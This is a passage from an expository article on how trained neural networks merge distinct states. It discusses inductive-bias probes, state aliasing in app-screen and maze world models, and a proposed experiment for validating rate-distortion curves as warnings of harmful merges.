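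Researchers can sometimes watch the merging directly if the network is small enough. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts an automaton from a recurrent network at each stage of training on a parity task, in which the network outputs whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones so far. The automaton first grew into a tree that fitted the training data. As the training loss reached zero, its states merged until only a finite number remained, and the network then generalised to all data. Those merges were correct because parity doesn't depend on the order of the digits.

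### The inductive-bias probe

A network may separate states well enough for its original task but merge them when it learns a new one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this by training a network on many small, artificial tasks and examining how it extrapolates.

For the lift, the experimenter would give each floor a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few labelled histories. The network would then predict labels for other histories. Repeating this with fresh labels gives two measures:

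- **Respecting states:** how consistently the network gives the same label to histories that end on the same floor.
- **Distinguishing states:** how often it gives different labels to histories that end on different floors.

Floors 2 and 3 would have the same random label in about half of the tasks. The probability that the network would give them the same label in all of ten tasks by chance is about one in a thousand.

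In their main example, planetary motion, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained copies of it on 100 artificial tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states, and they also often made different predictions for states that were very similar.

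They also trained the network to predict gravitational forces and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true states.

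The training data may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit around a much heavier star hardly does, so recording the mass would barely improve a network's predictions of orbits. This cannot explain why distance disappeared from some of the formulas. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that transformers can avoid the failure and learn a Newtonian model if their design favours spatial smoothness, stability and reliance on recent positions.

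The results for Othello bear more directly on merging. Vafa and colleagues compared networks that had first learned to predict moves with untrained networks of the same design. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

| Network | Respecting boards, untrained | Respecting boards, pretrained | Distinguishing boards, untrained | Distinguishing boards, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
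| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning to predict moves made all five networks worse at distinguishing boards. Four also got better at recognising equal boards, as one would expect if they were merging more contexts whether or not the boards were equal. The transformer did not improve at recognising equal boards.

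Different Othello boards can allow the same legal moves, and all five networks were more likely to treat such boards alike than boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Merging these boards did not hurt the choice of a legal move, but it did hurt new tasks such as judging who had more pieces. Networks that did better on the probe were also better at learning three such tasks.

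The probe changes the network's weights, so it tests what the network learns easily as well as what its original code contains. A poor score could mean that the distinction is present but hard to learn from a few examples.

### Merged states in agents' world models

If a world model's input leaves out a distinction, the agent that plans with the model loses that distinction before the network processes anything. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action.

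*The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that predict how an app's screen will change after a tap. If an agent moves a file and then opens another page, the screen may look the same as it would if the file had never moved. This is an example of state aliasing, in which identical inputs come from different states with different futures. Liu and colleagues collected 800 pairs of histories from real Android apps. Both histories in a pair had the same current screen and proposed action, but the action had a different result in each.

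A model that receives only the screen and the action must make the same prediction for both histories. Like any merge, this adds an average loss of at least the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the correct predictions, which is 0.69 nats if both results are certain and equally common. More training or a larger network cannot reduce this minimum. Liu and colleagues therefore count a pair as correct only if the model predicts both results correctly. A model that always gave the same answer within a pair could get half of the individual predictions right without getting any pair right.

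Giving the models the full history or a summary of it helped only partly. Even when the history clearly recorded an operation's result, the recovered state sometimes linked that result to the wrong object.

In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) examine a later stage, when the agent imagines the results of different actions. Their score is the probability that a random pair of imagined futures with different outcomes lies farther apart in the network's code than a random pair with the same outcome, so 0.5 is chance.

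In a maze with many similar-looking corridors, a model trained mainly to reconstruct images scored 0.58 and reached its goal in 52% of trials. The best of five standard models scored 0.70 and succeeded in 67%. Zhou and Zhang's model, trained to separate futures with different outcomes, scored 0.86 and succeeded in 79%. Some of that gain may come from training on the simulator's hidden outcome labels, which the other models were not given.

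Across the five standard models, the score's correlation with success was 0.95 in the maze and 0.94 in a task that involved pushing hidden objects. But with only five models, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to nearly 1 for a correlation of 0.94. The score also measures distance, so a low value can mean that the codes are close together but not identical.

### Reading the curve and the tests together

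An early rise means that distortion in the rare context starts to climb at a higher rate than distortion in common contexts, or is already high before any further compression. Combining this evidence with the merge tests gives four cases:

| | The tests confirm a harmful merge | The tests find no harmful merge |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare-context distortion rises early** | Over-generalisation | The readout fails to use a distinction that the code still holds |
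| **The rare-context curve stays flat and low** | The distortion measure or the test contexts missed the merge | Support for sound generalisation |

**An early rise in the curve with a harmful merge** is the failure this test should detect. The network then needs more capacity, less compression or more training data in which the distinction between the merged contexts matters.

**An early rise without a merge** should be rare if the analyst fits a good decoder at every rate. When it does happen, the analyst probably used the network's own readout or fitted a decoder that was too weak. If the readout is the problem, training the later layers further may help.

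**The curve can be flat despite a harmful merge** if the training questions never depend on the lost distinction, as with models trained only on weekday opening hours, or if the distortion measure gives it too little weight, as pixel error does for the small sign in the robot's building. State aliasing is a less obvious cause. The usual curve measures how much worse predictions from the code are than the best predictions from the input. If the input omits the file's location, both are equally poor, so the extra loss is zero even though the model loses 0.69 nats on every such prediction. Computing the curve with the full history as the input would reveal the loss.

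**A flat curve without a harmful merge** is evidence of sound generalisation only for the contexts tested. If 60 randomly chosen pairs of contexts all pass, up to 5% of similar pairs could still fail, at 95% confidence. This case includes models that have merged contexts harmlessly.

### The missing validation study

No published study seems to have measured curves on trained networks, used them to predict which states the networks had merged, and then checked those predictions against known states. Several have done part of this. Dalla Riva compared predicted merges with exact solutions for known languages, but his curves describe ideal codes, not trained networks. *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* (2019) uses rate-distortion curves from known automata to judge how well recurrent networks predict, not which states they merge. Caglar and colleagues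 checked in simulations whether they could recover the shape of a curve. The tests on taxi routes and Othello had known states but did not measure rates.

Without such a study, we can't know how often a warning from a curve is correct. Suppose a network has merged 10 out of 1,000 pairs of contexts. If early rises flag 90% of the merged pairs and 5% of the others, they will produce 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the warnings will be correct.

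An experiment to measure these error rates could work as follows:

1. Build an artificial world with a known list of states, such as a large automaton. Bisimulation can supply the correct grouping, since Rosas shows that his rate-distortion method recovers it at zero distortion.
2. Include pairs of contexts whose rare member makes up between 10% and 0.1% of the data, with a wide range of critical prices. Add pairs that are safe to merge and pairs whose difference matters only in a later task.
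3. Train many networks of different sizes, with and without a penalty on rate. In some of them, damage the readout but leave the code intact.
4. Compress each network's code in steps, fit a new decoder at each step, and trace the per-context curves. Also trace them with the network's own readout.
5. Record which pairs the curves predict the original network has merged, before anyone tests for merges.
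6. Have another team apply the distinction test, new decoders and the inductive-bias probe to the original networks, without seeing the curves.

The last step requires data and decoders separate from those used to produce the curve. The curve already includes a measurement of distortion in the uncompressed network, so confirming a merge with the same decoder would partly check that measurement against itself. The predictions should also include merges that appear only when someone trains a smaller network on the same data, because a warning is most useful before the merge has happened.

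If the curves detect 80% of merges, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 62 merged pairs. Pairs from the same network are not independent, so the experiment would need more than 62, spread over many networks. The pairs that matter only in a later task provide a check, because curves from the training data should not predict whether those merges are harmful. If they seemed to predict this, information about the later task would probably have leaked into the analysis.

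The experiment should also compare the curves with warnings that need fewer measurements. One is the loss in each context at the network's normal rate, which takes a single measurement. Another is the critical price, which requires no measurements on the network. If either predicted merges as well as the full curve did, there would be little reason to trace the curve.
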